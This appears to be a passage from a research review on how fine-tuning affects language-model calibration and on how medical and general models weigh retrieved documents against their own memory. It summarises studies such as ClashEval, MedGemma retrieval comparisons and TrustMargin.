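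The nearly even split may also be partly due to how the study scored its measures. The twelve scores include average token probability, which is high when the model is sure, and average token entropy, which is high when it is unsure. For nearly every model and task, these two scores changed by similar amounts in opposite directions, such as +0.626 and −0.638 for BART on SQuAD. This would happen if the study did not reverse the sign of entropy, in which case many improvements in one score would appear as declines in the other. Taken alone, average token probability ranked answers better after SFT in 13 of the 18 pairings of model and task, including all six on SQuAD. Four of the five declines were in mathematics.

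A separate analysis in the same paper follows individual answers from the first round of training to the last. For 51% of Llama 3.1 8B's SQuAD answers, token-based confidence rose while quality fell. For 12%, confidence fell while quality rose. In a test on common misconceptions, one model first answered correctly that lightning can strike the same place twice, with a confidence of 0.39. After supervised fine-tuning, it denied this with a confidence of 0.70. Scores based on agreement between repeated answers more often drifted towards underconfidence, so whether a tuned model appears overconfident can depend on which score is used.

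### Questions that look familiar

*Confident in a Confidence Score* gives one reason why confidence can change when quality does not. SFT concentrates probability on answers like those in the training data, so the model may become more confident about anything that resembles that data. To test this, the study compared each test item with its closest match in the training set. Confidence was higher on items with closer matches in SQuAD and GSM8K. The correlation was statistically significant but small, and it doesn't prove that resemblance caused the confidence.

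A model tuned on thousands of questions about screening ages may be asked about a recommendation that changed after its training data were collected. The question is worded like the training questions, even though the correct answer has changed. If resemblance raises confidence, the model will be more confident in its outdated answer than it would be if the question were oddly worded, and a confidence gate will be more likely to skip the search. The developer's tests could miss this problem if their questions come from the same source as the training data, where familiar wording and correct answers usually go together. This is an inference from general models, and the small measured relationship suggests that resemblance is only one of several influences on confidence.

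### Training on facts the model already knows

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, found that Llama3-8B's calibration was worse when a larger share of its fine-tuning questions were ones it could already answer. They tuned the model on sets of equal size, which ranged from only questions it could not answer beforehand to only questions it could.

When the model was fine-tuned on known questions from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, test accuracy levelled off after about 200 training steps while confidence kept rising. By the end, average confidence was above 85% for both right and wrong answers. With training on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together, and AUROC at step 600 was 0.85, compared with 0.77 for known questions. The model has little left to learn from a known example, so the loss can fall further only if the model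 becomes more certain. That certainty carries over to test questions, including ones the model gets wrong.

The same pattern appeared on MedMCQA, medical exam questions that Wang, Shi and colleagues rewrote to require free-text answers. This is the most direct evidence here on medical tuning, and it suggests that a general model that already knows much of its medical training data is at particular risk of overconfidence. Removing a quarter of the known questions did not reliably help, since it improved calibration on one general dataset and worsened it on another. Penalizing high confidence on known examples worked better, cutting ECE on OpenBookQA from 0.112 to 0.025 with no loss of accuracy.

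Calibration fixes fitted to the training domain can also fail outside it. Temperature scaling adjusts all of a model's confidence scores with a single number, chosen using questions with known answers. When Wang, Shi and colleagues fitted that number on MedMCQA and tested the model on health questions from another benchmark, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.165 to 0.368.

### Training on facts the model does not know

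Fine-tuning on new facts seems to help calibration, but it can make a model forget old ones. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested a common conjecture in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, that training a model to state facts it has no basis for teaches it to make things up. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced that work with newer general models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not, then tested it on other facts it had known beforehand. Accuracy on these peaked at 93% and fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

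To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model invented places in real countries. Some had realistic names, such as Bergadena, a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names and by no more than 4 points with the codes. If the model had merely learned to answer whether or not it had the relevant facts, or had run out of storage, both kinds of name should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts.

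Their explanation is interference between similar names. In a simplified model of memory, one training step on a new fact changes the score of answer y for an old subject by:

change = η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ρ

Here η is the learning rate, the middle term is how strongly the step favours y, and ρ is the overlap between the model's internal representations of the new and old subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also makes the model more likely to place Milan in Greece, because it represents the two names similarly. Medical tuning might cause the same confusion, since many drug names share endings, as atorvastatin and rosuvastatin do, but the experiment did not cover drugs. It also counted only errors on questions the model had previously answered correctly, so a learned habit of guessing could still contribute to fabrication about things the model never knew.

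Penalizing the model for moving away from its earlier output probabilities reduced the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that errors depend less on the overall share of new facts than on whether a whole category is new. A medical dataset of mostly familiar facts could therefore still cause errors if everything it contains about one class of drugs is new. Adding a few known facts late in training reduced the errors.

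In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured prior knowledge in finer steps, sorting facts about places into five levels by how often the pretrained model completed them correctly. They then tuned five Llama models on each level separately. Accuracy without documents peaked at 240 examples. With 1,920 examples, LLaMA-3-8B did best after training on partly known facts. It scored 57.5% after training on facts it had got right between a quarter and half of the time, 53.9% after training on those it knew best, and 45.5% after training on those it never got right. Restoring the 20% of weights that had changed most to their pretrained values raised the lowest score by almost 10 points, so much of the damage came from changes the model did not need.

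The studies by Ye and colleagues and by Kaplan and colleagues measured accuracy but not confidence. They therefore did not test whether forgetting facts makes a model overconfident, which happens only if its confidence does not fall with its accuracy.

### Which kinds of tuning the evidence implicates

There is fairly strong evidence that general post-training as a whole worsens calibration, because the chat models in all three model families that Tan and colleagues tested were worse calibrated than their base models. The evidence against RL or DPO alone is weaker, since Olmo 2 was already overconfident after SFT, and further RL and DPO on Qwen3-4B lowered its average ECE. SFT does not always cause overconfidence. It improved calibration when the training data matched the test and included practice at self-judgement, but it produced overconfidence when the model already knew most of the answers.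 Training on unknown facts has been linked to forgetting and false answers, but the one study here that measured its effect on calibration found a benefit. None of these studies examined continued pretraining on medical textbooks or journals.

A domain-tuned model may also inherit overconfidence from the general model it was built on. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the general model behind Meditron3-8B, was overconfident on trivia without any medical training. To attribute a medical model's overconfidence to its medical tuning, a researcher would have to test it and its general model on the same questions with the same measure of confidence.

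## Medical models with and without retrieved passages

One way to look for overreliance on memory is to compare how much retrieved passages help a medically tuned model and its general counterpart. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) compared Gemma 3 4B, a general Google model with about 4 billion weights, with MedGemma 4B, Google's medical version of it. Retrieval did not significantly help either model, and the medical model's score fell slightly. Either useless passages or overreliance on memory could explain this result, but most of the evidence from medical studies fits useless passages better.

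### Four setups on the same questions

The test used 1,273 questions from MedQA, which are written in the style of the US medical licensing exam and have four possible answers. Buskila asked each question three times per setup and took the majority answer. The passages were explanations from MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions. The search system supplied up to three passages per question and found at least one for about 96% of questions. The prompt included a warning that the passages might not be relevant.

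| Model | Accuracy without passages | Accuracy with passages | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.4% | 47.3% | 156 | 145 | 0.56 |
| MedGemma 4B | 53.3% | 51.4% | 124 | 148 | 0.16 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which considers only the questions that one setup got right and the other got wrong. If retrieval made no difference overall, a split at least as uneven as MedGemma's would occur about 16% of the time, so MedGemma's 1.9-point loss with retrieval could easily be chance. Medical tuning had a much clearer effect. MedGemma beat Gemma by 6.8 points without passages (p < 0.0001) and by 4.1 points with them (p = 0.005).

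Both models scored lower than in Google's own tests. *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) gives 64.4% for MedGemma 4B and 50.7% for Gemma 3 4B on the same benchmark. Buskila ran compressed versions that store each weight in about 4 bits, and the compression may have lowered MedGemma's score more than Gemma's. Neither model is strong by current standards, since *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists 95.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger general model.

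### Influence without benefit

The retrieved passages affected MedGemma's answers. With them, its answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 272 questions, or 21%, compared with 24% for Gemma. The total share of changed answers is probably higher, because these counts leave out switches from one wrong answer to another. Random variation explains little of this, since each setup's three answers to a question agreed about 99% of the time.

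The passages therefore seem to have influenced MedGemma without helping it, but some of the changes may have come from the longer, differently worded prompt. A control with irrelevant passages would have shown how many, but Buskila did not run one. Buskila also did not check whether the passages contained the answers.

The same counts help explain why the medical model fared worse with retrieval. Let a be a model's accuracy without passages, c the share of its wrong answers that the passages correct, and d the share of its right answers that they spoil. The change in accuracy is then:

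gain = (1 − a) × c − a × d

With retrieved passages, Gemma corrected 23% of its wrong answers (c) and lost 25% of its right ones (d). For MedGemma, the rates were 21% and 22%. With Gemma's rates and its own starting accuracy, MedGemma would have lost 2.4 points, slightly more than it actually did. Its worse result can therefore be explained without any difference in how it used the passages, because its higher starting accuracy left fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to lose. MedGemma's slightly lower rates could reflect more reliance on memory, but the difference is small.

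### Why the passages may not have helped

Buskila suggests four explanations and says that the experiment cannot rule any of them out. Each would need a different follow-up test:

| Explanation | Test | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The questions require reasoning more than facts | Supply a passage that contains the needed fact | Little gain |
| The explanations are a poor source | Keep the models and change the collection | A gain with the better source |
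| A 4B model cannot read three passages and solve the question at once | Repeat the test with larger versions | Larger gains |
| MedGemma already knows what the passages say, and conflicts with its memory may interfere | Ask about facts published after its training | MedGemma gains about as much as Gemma |

Only the last explanation concerns the model's memory, and it doesn't require overconfidence, because even a well-calibrated model gains nothing from a passage that repeats what it knows. *MedGemma Technical Report* offers some support for this explanation. It lists both MedQA and MedMCQA among the training data, so MedGemma was probably trained on many of the questions whose explanations Buskila retrieved, though not necessarily on the explanations.

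The source of the passages and the search method also seem to matter. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* used the same 1,273 questions but retrieved from medical textbooks. With retrieval, the medical model Llama3-Med42-8B improved from 55.5% to 60.5% (p = 0.00027), though the 60.5% is somewhat inflated because it is the best result from many settings tried on the test questions. A general Gemma 3 model scored 55.9% without retrieval and between 53.7% and 58.8% with it, so the choice of retrieval settings alone could turn a loss into a gain. Preliminary trials that cut the textbooks into fixed-length pieces, as Buskila did with the explanations, did about as well as no retrieval.

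In that study, the medical model gained more from retrieved passages than the general one, the opposite of what we would expect from an overconfident model. However, the two models come from different families, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of medical tuning. The results also somewhat support the reasoning explanation. When Med42 wrote out its reasoning before answering, it scored 59.7% without passages and 60.3% with them, an insignificant difference. Reasoning alone produced most of the improvement that retrieval offered.

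Other tests confirm that medical models respond to supplied text. In *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (2025), misleading context reduced the accuracy of each of five models, including MedGemma 4B and 27B, by 47% to 68%. Zhang and colleagues found that an incorrect document lowered the accuracy of the medical model Meditron3-8B by 21.6 points. These texts were deliberately wrong or misleading, so they may have influenced the models more than ordinary search results would.

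### Five general models on ten datasets

In a much larger study, *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) found similarly weak effects. They tested five general instruction-tuned models with 7 to 72 billion weights on ten biomedical datasets, using four search methods and four collections. The collections ranged from PubMed abstracts and medical textbooks to Yahoo Answers. They describe the effect of retrieval as small and inconsistent, typically within 1 to 2 points.

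That summary fits the open-ended questions, which they scored by word overlap with a reference answer. The largest average gain on these questions was 1.2 points, for Llama-3.1-8B with PubMed abstracts. On multiple-choice questions, retrieval often did more harm. Mistral-7B's average accuracy fell from 75.7% to between 68.6% and 72.3%, depending on the collection. The two largest models did not gain consistently either, so model size alone probably does not explain Buskila's result.

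Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the models' limited ability to use evidence. Most of their design cannot show this, because it records only final scores. An unchanged score could mean that the model ignored a useful passage, that the passage was useless, or that the model already knew the answer. They also note that expert and lay collections gave similar results, but this could be because neither often contained what the questions required. They concede in their conclusion that the experiments "do not directly measure evidence utilization or grounding".

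One smaller experiment comes closer. It used 100 yes/no/maybe research questions from PubMedQA for which a language model judged that every search method had found enough information. With passages from BM25, a word-matching method, Llama-3.1-70B improved from 41% to 66% and Llama-3.1-8B from 41% to 58%, while Qwen2.5-72B fell from 38% to 35%. If the judge was right about the passages, the Qwen result suggests poor use of evidence, but a difference of a few points means little with only 100 questions.

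They then mixed in 20 unrelated documents, and Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 66% to 26%, well below the 41% it scored with no documents. Relying too heavily on its memory would have protected the model from this noise. Some of the new errors may have been cautious answers of "maybe", which count as wrong when the correct answer is yes or no.

### What experts found in the retrieved passages

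In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) measured whether the passages were relevant and whether the models used them, two questions the larger study had left open. Eighteen medical experts examined the answers that two general models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, gave to 100 patient questions and 100 exam-style questions. The search system returned 16 passages for each question. The experts counted a passage as relevant if it at least partly supported a statement that a correct answer must contain.

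Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passages. For exam-style questions, those figures were 15% and 37%, and all 16 passages together supported only 26% of the essential statements. If Buskila's three passages per question were no better, they often contained little that would help answer the question.

The models also left relevant passages uncited. On average, a question had about 3.5 relevant passages, of which GPT-4o cited 1.8 and Llama 1.2. Both cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones, 2.6 for GPT-4o and 1.6 for Llama. Citation is an imperfect measure of use, because a model can draw on a passage without citing it or cite one that had no effect. It may also not need a second passage that supports the same statement.

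GPT-4o did not always cite retrieved passages that supported essential statements. Its answers covered 60.6% of the statements whose supporting passages it left uncited, compared with 65.3% of the same statements when it answered without retrieval. If the model had only answered from memory, coverage should have stayed about the same. Kim and colleagues suggest that other passages distracted it.

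Their examples also include models that abandoned correct knowledge because they relied too much on retrieved text. GPT-4o correctly judged a patient's prolactin level of 28 ng/mL to be normal. After retrieval supplied a passage with an upper limit of 25, which did not apply to that patient, the model called the level abnormal. When a user asked whether poison ivy is contagious between people, the search returned pages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama described her instead of the plant.

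The strongest evidence that passage quality matters comes from two changes Kim and colleagues made to the pipeline. They trained a filter on the experts' relevance labels to remove irrelevant passages, and used the model's first answer as a new search query. Ordinary retrieval had lowered Llama's accuracy on MedQA from 67.2% to between 63.6% and 66.0%. With both changes, accuracy reached 76.2% at the best setting. The generator's weights did not change, so a fixed tendency to disregard documents cannot explain the earlier loss. GPT-4o, which already scored 92.2% without retrieval, did not improve on MedQA.

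These baselines are also a reason for caution about the larger study. Nourbakhsh and colleagues report 83.8% for Llama-3.1-8B on MedQA without retrieval, about 17 points more than Kim and colleagues do. Differences in test setup can evidently affect scores more than retrieval does.

### MedGemma with the right documents

*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) tested a larger pair, Gemma 27B and MedGemma 27B, on a task that depends much more on documents. The models had to write the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses, studies that combine the results of earlier research. In one condition, they received only the title and reasoned from memory. In others, they also received abstracts, either found by a search or taken from the exact studies the original meta-analysis used. Three language models scored the conclusions from 0 to 5.

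| Documents supplied | Gemma 27B | MedGemma 27B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 2.17 | 0.40 |
| Five per search | 2.37 | 2.68 | 0.31 |
| Ten per search | 2.31 | 2.46 | 0.15 |
| All the correct abstracts | 2.58 | 2.72 | 0.14 |

MedGemma's advantage was significant without documents (p = 0.004) but not with the correct abstracts (p = 0.054). Ha and colleagues conclude that external documents largely cancel the benefit of medical tuning. This conclusion holds best when the model is given the correct abstracts, since most of the advantage remained with five documents per search. They also did not test whether the advantage had shrunk significantly. Human annotators, who scored only 20 of the meta-analyses, found no significant advantage with or without the correct abstracts.

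MedGemma's own improvement matters more for the question of overconfidence. The correct abstracts raised its score by about 0.55, so medical tuning had not stopped it from using documents. Gemma gained more, about 0.81, but it also had more room to improve.

MedGemma followed false documents too. When Ha and colleagues reversed the factual claims in the abstracts, its score fell to 1.00, below the 1.80 it scored from the title alone with no reasoning steps. The task encourages this because the model has to summarise the evidence rather than choose between the evidence and what it learned in training.

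### How documents change confidence

None of these comparisons measured the models' confidence. Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, did so for nine models, two of them medical. They used 2,206 MedMCQA questions and, instead of running a search, supplied either the explanation of the correct answer or three explanations from unrelated questions. Confidence was the probability of the model's preferred option, as a share of the total for all four options. These are the results with the documents placed before the question:

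| Model | Type | Accuracy: no document | Accuracy: correct explanation | Accuracy: three unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-70B | Medical | 35.5% | 67.7% | 36.0% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | General | 38.3% | 72.6% | 32.1% |
| PMC-Llama-13B | Medical | 38.1% | 32.7% | 27.0% |
| Phi-3.5 | General | 51.5% | 86.1% | 51.8% |

Meditron, a version of Llama 2 further pretrained on medical text, gained almost as much from the explanation as the chat version of Llama 2. Its calibration error rose from 6.4 to 17.7 points because it became underconfident. With the explanation, its average confidence was only about 0.50, while its accuracy was 67.7%. Meditron was more sensitive to unrelated text, however. When two unrelated texts accompanied the explanation, its accuracy fell to 54.0%, compared with 75.3% for Llama 2.

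Without documents, PMC-Llama looked overconfident, with an average confidence of about 0.54 and an accuracy of 38.1%. Adding the correct explanation did not improve its accuracy and lowered its confidence to about 0.32, not far above the 0.25 of a random guess. The model seems to have had trouble with the longer input, since relying on its memory would have left both its confidence and its answers unchanged. The general model Llama-3.1-70B seems to have had the same trouble, as its accuracy fell from 59.0% to 20.9%.

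Giving Phi-3.5 three unrelated texts barely changed its accuracy but raised its average confidence in wrong answers from 0.51 to 0.80. This is a clear exception to Ozaki and colleagues' conclusion that irrelevant documents rarely increase confidence. Such an increase could lead a system to choose a wrong answer if it answers before and after a search and keeps the more confident answer, as in *Know When You're Wrong*.

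A small gain from retrieval is therefore not by itself evidence of overconfidence. Showing that overconfidence is the cause would require finding questions that the model gets wrong with high confidence, supplying passages that experts have confirmed contain the answer, and counting how often the model keeps its original answer. Ozaki and colleagues came closest, but they reported averages and did not follow individual wrong answers. Meditron's average confidence in the answers it still got wrong after reading the explanation was only 0.43.

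## When memory and document disagree

Giving a model a document that contradicts its own answer, then counting which answer it gives, is a more direct test than comparing average scores. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) ran this test in *ClashEval* on six general models, using both right and wrong documents. The models seldom kept a wrong answer when the document was right, but they often gave up a right answer when the document was wrong. This is the strongest evidence against the simple account that overconfident models fail because they ignore retrieved documents. Tests on newer models and on medically tuned ones mostly gave similar results, though in some of them models also resisted documents they should have followed.

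### How ClashEval altered its documents

Wu and colleagues collected 1,294 questions, each with a document that contains the answer. The questions cover drug doses (from UpToDate, a reference site for clinicians), news stories from March 2024, Olympic records, and dates, names and places from Wikipedia. The researchers then replaced the answer in each document with a series of wrong ones. They multiplied doses, news figures and records by factors from 0.1 to 10, and moved years by up to a century. They made slight, significant or comical changes to names and places, so Miami became Fort Lauderdale, the invented city of Marisole, or "Miameme".

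One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for treating agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. These are its answers with five versions of the document:

| Dose in the document | 3 mg | 12 mg | 30 mg (right) | 45 mg | 300 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answer | 20 mg | 20 mg | 30 mg | 45 mg | 20 mg |

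The model corrected itself when the document was right, but it also accepted a dose 50% too high. Across the dataset, models followed a document less often the further its value was from their own answer. This tendency gives some protection against absurd documents but less against outdated ones, because an old guideline often differs only slightly from the current one, as 50 does from 45 in the screening example.

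### Two errors of very different size

| Model | Kept its own answer when only the document was right | Followed the document when only memory was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.2% | 31.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 5.1% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.4% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 60.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.7% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.1% | 52.9% |

In the remaining cases, the model gave the right answer or one that matched neither source.

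These models were poorly calibrated, but they still usually gave up a wrong answer when the document had the right one. Without documents, Llama 3's answers had an average token probability of 0.73, but only 23% of them were right. Although it was badly overconfident by this measure, it kept its own answer in only 4.1% of the cases where the document was right and it was wrong. GPT-4o was also overconfident on drug doses, where its answers had an average probability of 0.82 and 58% were right.

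ClashEval contains far more wrong documents than an ordinary search returns, so its percentages do not show how common each error would be in practice. If the document were right in 95% of such conflicts, GPT-4o would wrongly keep its own answer in 3.9% of them and wrongly follow the document in 3.0%. The prompt also told the models to use the supplied text, which was usually a single document. When Wu and colleagues added four similar documents, GPT-4o followed the wrong one less often (38% of cases instead of 58%), but Claude Opus also followed the right one less often (78% instead of 90%).

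### Confidence lowers the use of documents without ending it

In *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) report an apparently conflicting result, that models use documents less as their confidence rises. They asked three general models (Llama 2 Chat 7B and two versions of GPT-3.5) whether they were certain of their answers, once plainly and once with a warning that the model would be punished for being certain and wrong. After combining the replies into four levels of confidence, they gave the models either a document with the right answer or the same document with "Tom" in place of the answer. The prompt let the models choose between the document and their own knowledge.

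Part of the decline in reliance on right documents may come from how reliance was measured. Ni and colleagues counted a document as used if the model's answer overlapped with it more than before. Confident answers are more likely to be right, and a model that already had the right answer could not increase the overlap much. The "Tom" documents avoid this problem because the researchers counted right answers that became wrong. Reliance on these documents also fell as confidence rose.

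Both findings can hold because Ni and colleagues describe how reliance on documents changes with confidence, while ClashEval's main result concerns how high that reliance is overall. Ni and colleagues also call overall dependence on documents "quite high", whether or not the documents were right. In ClashEval, Wu and colleagues also found that reliance falls as confidence rises. The lines they fitted for each model and field had slopes from −0.1 to −0.45. At the steepest slope, a rise of 0.1 in the probability of the model's own answer lowers its rate of following the document by 4.5 percentage points. If such a model followed 95% of documents at a probability of 0.1, it would still follow 59% at a probability of 0.9.

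Overconfidence therefore makes a model only somewhat harder to correct. It may matter more when the model decides whether to search, because an overconfident model can skip the search altogether.

### Newer general models

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five newer models on 450 factual questions, each paired with a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. When the sentence simply came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the model had already answered the question earlier in the conversation, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%, and to about 71% on the best-known subjects. A system that drafts an answer before reading the documents could therefore be harder to correct than one that reads them first.

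The resistance was not concentrated in cases where the model's own answer was wrong. When models were reminded of their earlier answers, Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence in 83.0% of cases where its answer had been wrong and 56.6% where it had been right. The other four models showed no significant difference between the two.

GPT-5.2 made both kinds of error in *Task Matters*, a study by Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025). They first established what the model believed, then gave it passages that agreed or disagreed with that belief. When told to answer only from the passage, the model was about 31 points less accurate with an implausible contradicting passage than with one that agreed. When told to answer only from memory, it was 89.2% accurate with an agreeing passage but 33.7% accurate with a plausible contradicting one. As in ClashEval, implausible contradictions did less harm, leaving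 accuracy at 71.8%.

A model that doesn't repeat a false answer from a document may still give a different wrong answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) examined 2,350 answers that three small general models gave after reading misleading passages. Of these, 59.6% were the planted answer, 36.2% were other wrong answers, and only 4.3% were right answers from memory.

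Small changes in a test can also change how often a model answers from memory rather than from the document. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models false statements about capitals and other simple facts. Rewording the question changed how often Qwen3-14B gave the remembered answer by as much as 95 percentage points, so a rate measured with one prompt is a poor guide to how a model will behave in a different system. Post-training, which includes the instruction tuning that Goyal and colleagues tracked, made Qwen3 models give remembered answers less often, by 12.7 points on average, but made the Instruct versions of Ministral-3 give them more often, by 20.9 points.

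### Medically tuned models

HealthContradict, by Zhang and colleagues, is the closest test of domain tuning. It pairs yes/no health questions with real web pages that give opposite answers. After reading a correct page, the medical model Meditron3-8B repeated its original wrong answer in 38.3% of cases, compared with 66.5% for its general counterpart, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Incorrect pages changed 31.9% of Meditron's right answers to wrong ones, and 58.7% of Llama's.

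Both models failed to correct a wrong answer more often than they were misled, the reverse of the ClashEval result. Zhang and colleagues call this failure over-reliance on parametric knowledge, but a yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so a model that misreads the page can appear to have relied on its memory. The pages averaged more than 2,300 words, and misreading seems to have been common. A correct page even lowered Llama's accuracy by 7.9 points, a drop that reliance on memory could not have caused.

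The medical model's confidence also tracked the evidence better. Meditron's confidence rose with correct pages and fell with incorrect ones, while that of Llama, the general model, stayed close to 1.0 throughout.

A second pair of models gave a different result. Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B beat its general counterpart when given correct pages (87.6% to 76.7%) but did worse when given incorrect ones (41.5% to 54.7%). Medical tuning seems to have made this model more responsive to documents in general, but no better at distinguishing correct ones from incorrect ones.

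Medical tuning also gave little protection against absurd evidence in *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026), which replaced the treatments in reports of real clinical trials with nonsense words, unrelated drugs, objects such as bowling balls, or poisons such as mustard gas. Even when a prompt encouraged scepticism, these replacements raised the share of "uncertain" answers by an average of less than 13 percentage points in each of nine models. HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was no more sensitive to them than the general models. The questions were about what the supplied studies showed, which encourages a model to accept them. Still, a model that relied too heavily on its medical knowledge should have rejected mustard gas as a treatment.

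### Why always following the document only exchanges one error for the other

A developer who worries that models will answer from memory might instruct them always to follow the document. When Jeripity Venkata told the five models to use only the document, all of them followed the false sentence every time. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed it 6% of the time and Claude 8%, but DeepSeek V3 followed it 71% of the time. But either instruction fails whenever the favoured source is wrong.

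Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, show that any fixed rule has a version of this problem. Consider only conflicts in which exactly one source is right, and let f be the share in which it is the document. If a rule gives the right answer at rate a when the document is right and at rate b when memory is right, its accuracy is:

accuracy = f × a + (1 − f) × b

This is a straight line in f. Always following the document sets a to 1 and b to 0, so accuracy equals f. The table compares that rule with its opposite and with the rates from ClashEval, assuming that a and b stay the same as f changes:

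| Rule or model | f = 50% | f = 70% | f = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the document | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Always keep to memory | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| GPT-4o in ClashEval | 61.5% | 73.0% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus in ClashEval | 74.3% | 80.6% | 86.9% |

Always following the document beats GPT-4o only when f is above about 77%, and Claude Opus only when it is above about 86%.

When a model's memory and a retrieved document disagree, how often the document is right depends partly on how much the model knows. Suppose 90% of documents are right, and that errors in documents and memory are independent. If the model's memory is right half the time, the document is right in 90% of the conflicts where exactly one source is right. If its memory is right 80% of the time, that share falls to 69%, because a larger share of the conflicts comes from bad documents. An instruction about which source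 to trust that suits a general model may therefore be wrong for a medical model with better knowledge, even if both use the same search system.

To test the argument, Pham Van and Tran kept each question fixed and changed only the facts in its context. They compared thirteen existing methods, and none did well with both right and wrong contexts. One of them, AdaCAD, gives the context more weight the more the context changes the model's next-word probabilities. A large change shows that the context conflicts with the model's memory, but not which is right. With wrong contexts, the average weight was 0.375 when the general model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could answer correctly from memory and 0.367 when it could not. AdaCAD had the best score of any method when the context was right. But when the context was wrong and Llama could answer correctly from memory, AdaCAD answered wrongly 69.7% of the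 time, compared with 19.9% for ordinary prompting.

Their alternative combines an estimate of how reliable the model's knowledge is on the question with the developer's estimate of how often the document is right. Suppose the first estimate favours memory by four to one. If documents are right in 90% of conflicts, the prior odds are nine to one for the document, and the combined odds still favour it by nine to four. If documents are right in only half, the combined odds favour memory by four to one. On Llama, this approach scored 35.0 (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), against 27.5 for the best existing method. The advantage disappeared where the model lacked the relevant knowledge.

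### Choosing between two finished answers

Another approach is to have the model compare its own answer with the document's before choosing one. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with prompts. With altered contexts, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 63.0% of questions right under a standard prompt and 73.5% when told to override claims that conflict with established facts. Accuracy rose to 78.1% when it also had to write out both answers and examine the claim on which they differed. The full comparison improved three Claude models by only 2.2 to 4.6 points. These figures cover only altered contexts, so they do not show whether the prompts also led models to reject good documents.

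Wu and colleagues instead used token probabilities to choose between the model's answers with and without the document. Their simplest method keeps the answer with the higher average probability. A refined version ranks each answer's probability against others of the same kind, because answers written with documents have a different range of probabilities. This version raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. The model wrongly followed the document in 10.7% of all conflicts, down from 30.4%, but wrongly kept its own answer in 8.5%, up from 2.1%.

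Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMargin*, add a check on whether the passages support the answer to the particular question. The model first writes a direct answer, D, without documents and a retrieved answer, R, with them. TrustMargin then scores both with the same model's probabilities, without training or another model as judge. Let ℓ(y | x) be the average log-probability of the tokens in answer y, given input x. For question q and passages P, the method computes:

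prior margin = ℓ(R | q) − ℓ(D | q)

support(y) = ℓ(y | q, P) − ℓ(y | P)

binding margin = support(R) − support(D)

trust score = prior margin + 0.5 × binding margin

The prior margin measures how plausible the retrieved answer, R, is to the model without the passages. The binding margin measures how much more the question and passages together support R than the direct answer, D. Subtracting ℓ(y | P) discounts a name or number that is likely only because the passages mention it. TrustMargin chooses R if the trust score is above −1.5 and otherwise keeps D. The threshold is below zero because the model usually prefers D when it sees only the question.

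Xu and colleagues tested three general instruction-tuned Llama models on two sets of complex questions, with 20 passages for each question. The scores are averages of F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer:

| Model | Direct answer | Retrieved answer | TrustMargin | Perfect choice between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.8 | 26.2 | 29.0 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.6 | 27.7 | 35.5 | 42.2 |
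| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.3 | 36.3 | 42.6 | 50.2 |

TrustMargin recovered between 25% and 41% of the possible improvement over the better single source. With the 8B model, it chose the retrieved answer in 76% of cases where that answer was better, and the direct answer in 60% of cases where that was better. Removing the prior margin lowered the 8B model's score by 3.6 points, and removing the binding margin lowered it by 2.2.

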